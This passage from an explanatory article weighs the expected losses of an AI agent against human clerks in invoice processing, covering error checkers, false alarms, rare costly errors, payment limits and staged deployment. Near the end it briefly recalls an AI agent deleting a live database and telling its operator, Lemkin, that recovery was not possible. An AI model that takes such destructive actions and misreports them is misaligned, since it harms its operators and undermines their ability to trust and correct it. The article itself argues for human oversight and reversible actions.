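| Expected loss | $4,350 | $6,000 | $3,000, plus the price of the checker |

The agent makes 31% fewer errors than people but causes 38% more loss, entirely because a larger share of its errors is assumed to go unnoticed. People make 1.45 times as many errors as the agent, so the agent causes more loss only if its errors are more than 1.45 times as likely to go unnoticed. If 60% of people's errors went unnoticed, as is assumed for the agent, people's errors would cost $8,700 and the agent would be the better choice.

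The calculation also leaves out wages and the cost of correcting the errors that someone notices. The agent is cheaper overall, despite its errors, if its running costs are at least $1,650 lower than the clerks' wages for the same work. This is quite likely, because the clerks' typing alone would cost about $4,200 at five seconds per field and $30 an hour. However, the saving goes to the company, while some of the $50 losses may fall on suppliers or customers.

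The checker halves the agent's unnoticed errors, so it is worth adding if it costs less than the $3,000 it saves, or three cents per field. But the agent's total is lower than the people's $4,350 only if the checker costs less than $1,350. At $2,000, for example, the company should add the checker if it has already decided to use the agent, but the people's total would still be lower.

Halving the unnoticed errors requires both finding and correcting them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in American food assistance, assumes that an AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect and that human reviewers correct 80% of the real errors flagged. Together they fix 64% of detectable errors. If reviewers in the invoice example also corrected 80% of the real errors flagged, the checker would have to flag 62.5% of the unnoticed errors to halve them.

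False alarms can cost more than the checker saves. If the checker wrongly flagged 10% of correct fields, as the experts in *EduPanel* did with correct ratings, someone would have to review 9,980 correct fields. At one minute each and $30 an hour, this would cost $4,990.

Having a person check everything is also expensive. The agent's unnoticed errors cost an average of six cents per field, so at $30 an hour even a perfect check pays only if it takes less than about seven seconds. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an AI reviewer a similar choice about financial statements. Checking every line takes 27 minutes and missing an error loses ten hours, so a full check saves time on average if more than 4.5% of the statements contain an error. In 96% of its reviews, the AI checked either everything or nothing, and it switched to checking everything at an error rate somewhere between 2% and 5%.

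### Adding one rare, very costly error

Now suppose that some mistakes cost $500,000, for instance because the company pays a large invoice into the wrong account and can't get the money back. Suppose also that the agent makes such a mistake once in a million fields, and people once in ten million. The checker doesn't help, because it runs after the money has left.

| | People | Agent | Agent with a checker |
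|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from ordinary errors | $4,350 | $6,000 | $3,000 |
| Expected loss from the rare error | $5,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Total, without the price of the checker | $9,350 | $56,000 | $53,000 |

The rare error now accounts for about 90% of the agent's expected loss, so even a large improvement in the ordinary error rate would reduce that loss only slightly. But there is a 90% chance that the rare error won't happen in a batch of 100,000 fields. A manager who looks at one batch will therefore probably conclude that the agent costs $6,000.

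Testing is unlikely to show whether the agent makes the rare $500,000 error too often to be worth deploying. By the rule of three, it takes 3 million fields without such an error to show, with 95% confidence, that the agent makes it less than once in a million fields. Even much lower rates can change the decision. Without counting this error, the agent with a free checker had an advantage over people of $1,350 per 100,000 fields, which one extra $500,000 error per 37 million fields would cancel.

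Limiting the damage is usually easier than measuring such a low rate. Suppose the payment software blocks the agent from paying out more than $10,000 without a person's approval, and the person catches the mistake. The rare error then costs at most $10,000, and the agent's expected loss from it falls from $50,000 to $1,000. Applying the same limit to people lowers their expected loss from it to $100. The totals are now $4,000 for the agent with a checker and $4,450 for people, so the agent is again cheaper if the checker costs less than $450.

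Expected loss can also be the wrong measure for very large errors. A company with reserves of $300,000 might not survive a loss of $500,000, so it could reasonably refuse the risk even if the agent had the lower expected loss. For a similar reason, Rabanser and colleagues treat any worsening in an agent's safety metrics as a hard constraint. Their severity scale would be too narrow for the invoice example, because the worst violations count as only four times as bad as the mildest, while a $500,000 error is 10,000 times as large as a $50 one.

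### Questions to ask before deployment

Most of the figures in the example were assumptions, and a company would have to replace them with its own measurements. For any deployment, it should ask:

- How often do the agent and the people it would replace make mistakes on the same work, and how many of those mistakes go unnoticed?
- What is the most damaging thing the agent could do with the access it has?
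- Can someone undo its actions, how long would that take, and would anyone notice the mistake in time?
- How many cases could one mistake affect before someone stops the agent?
- Who could profit from deceiving it?
- Who bears the losses, did they agree to the risk, and can they appeal to a person with the power to change the result?

How much freedom to give an agent often depends on whether its actions can be undone. Suman Debnath of the AI infrastructure company Crusoe told Chaney (2026), in *Why AI Agents Fail in Production and How to Build Reliable Ones*, that agents are suited to working alone on tasks that people can easily reverse, such as drafting emails. Financial transactions and changes to live systems typically need human oversight. Debnath also recommends considering whether the agent has all the information it needs and whether the task is predictable. High costs or low confidence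 could also trigger human review, though agents' stated confidence is too weak a guide to rely on alone.

Whether an action is reversible can depend on preparation. Lemkin could restore the deleted database because a means of recovery existed and he tried it despite what the agent told him. A company should therefore test its backups before it gives an agent access, and make sure the agent can't delete them.

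Debnath suggests introducing agents in stages. The agent first observes how people do the work, then assists them, then acts with limited independence, and only later works alone. At the airline, the agent could start by drafting refunds for clerks to approve, then issue small refunds itself while clerks handle the rest. The airline could raise the limit as evidence accumulates, and lower it after a software update until the new version has passed the same tests.
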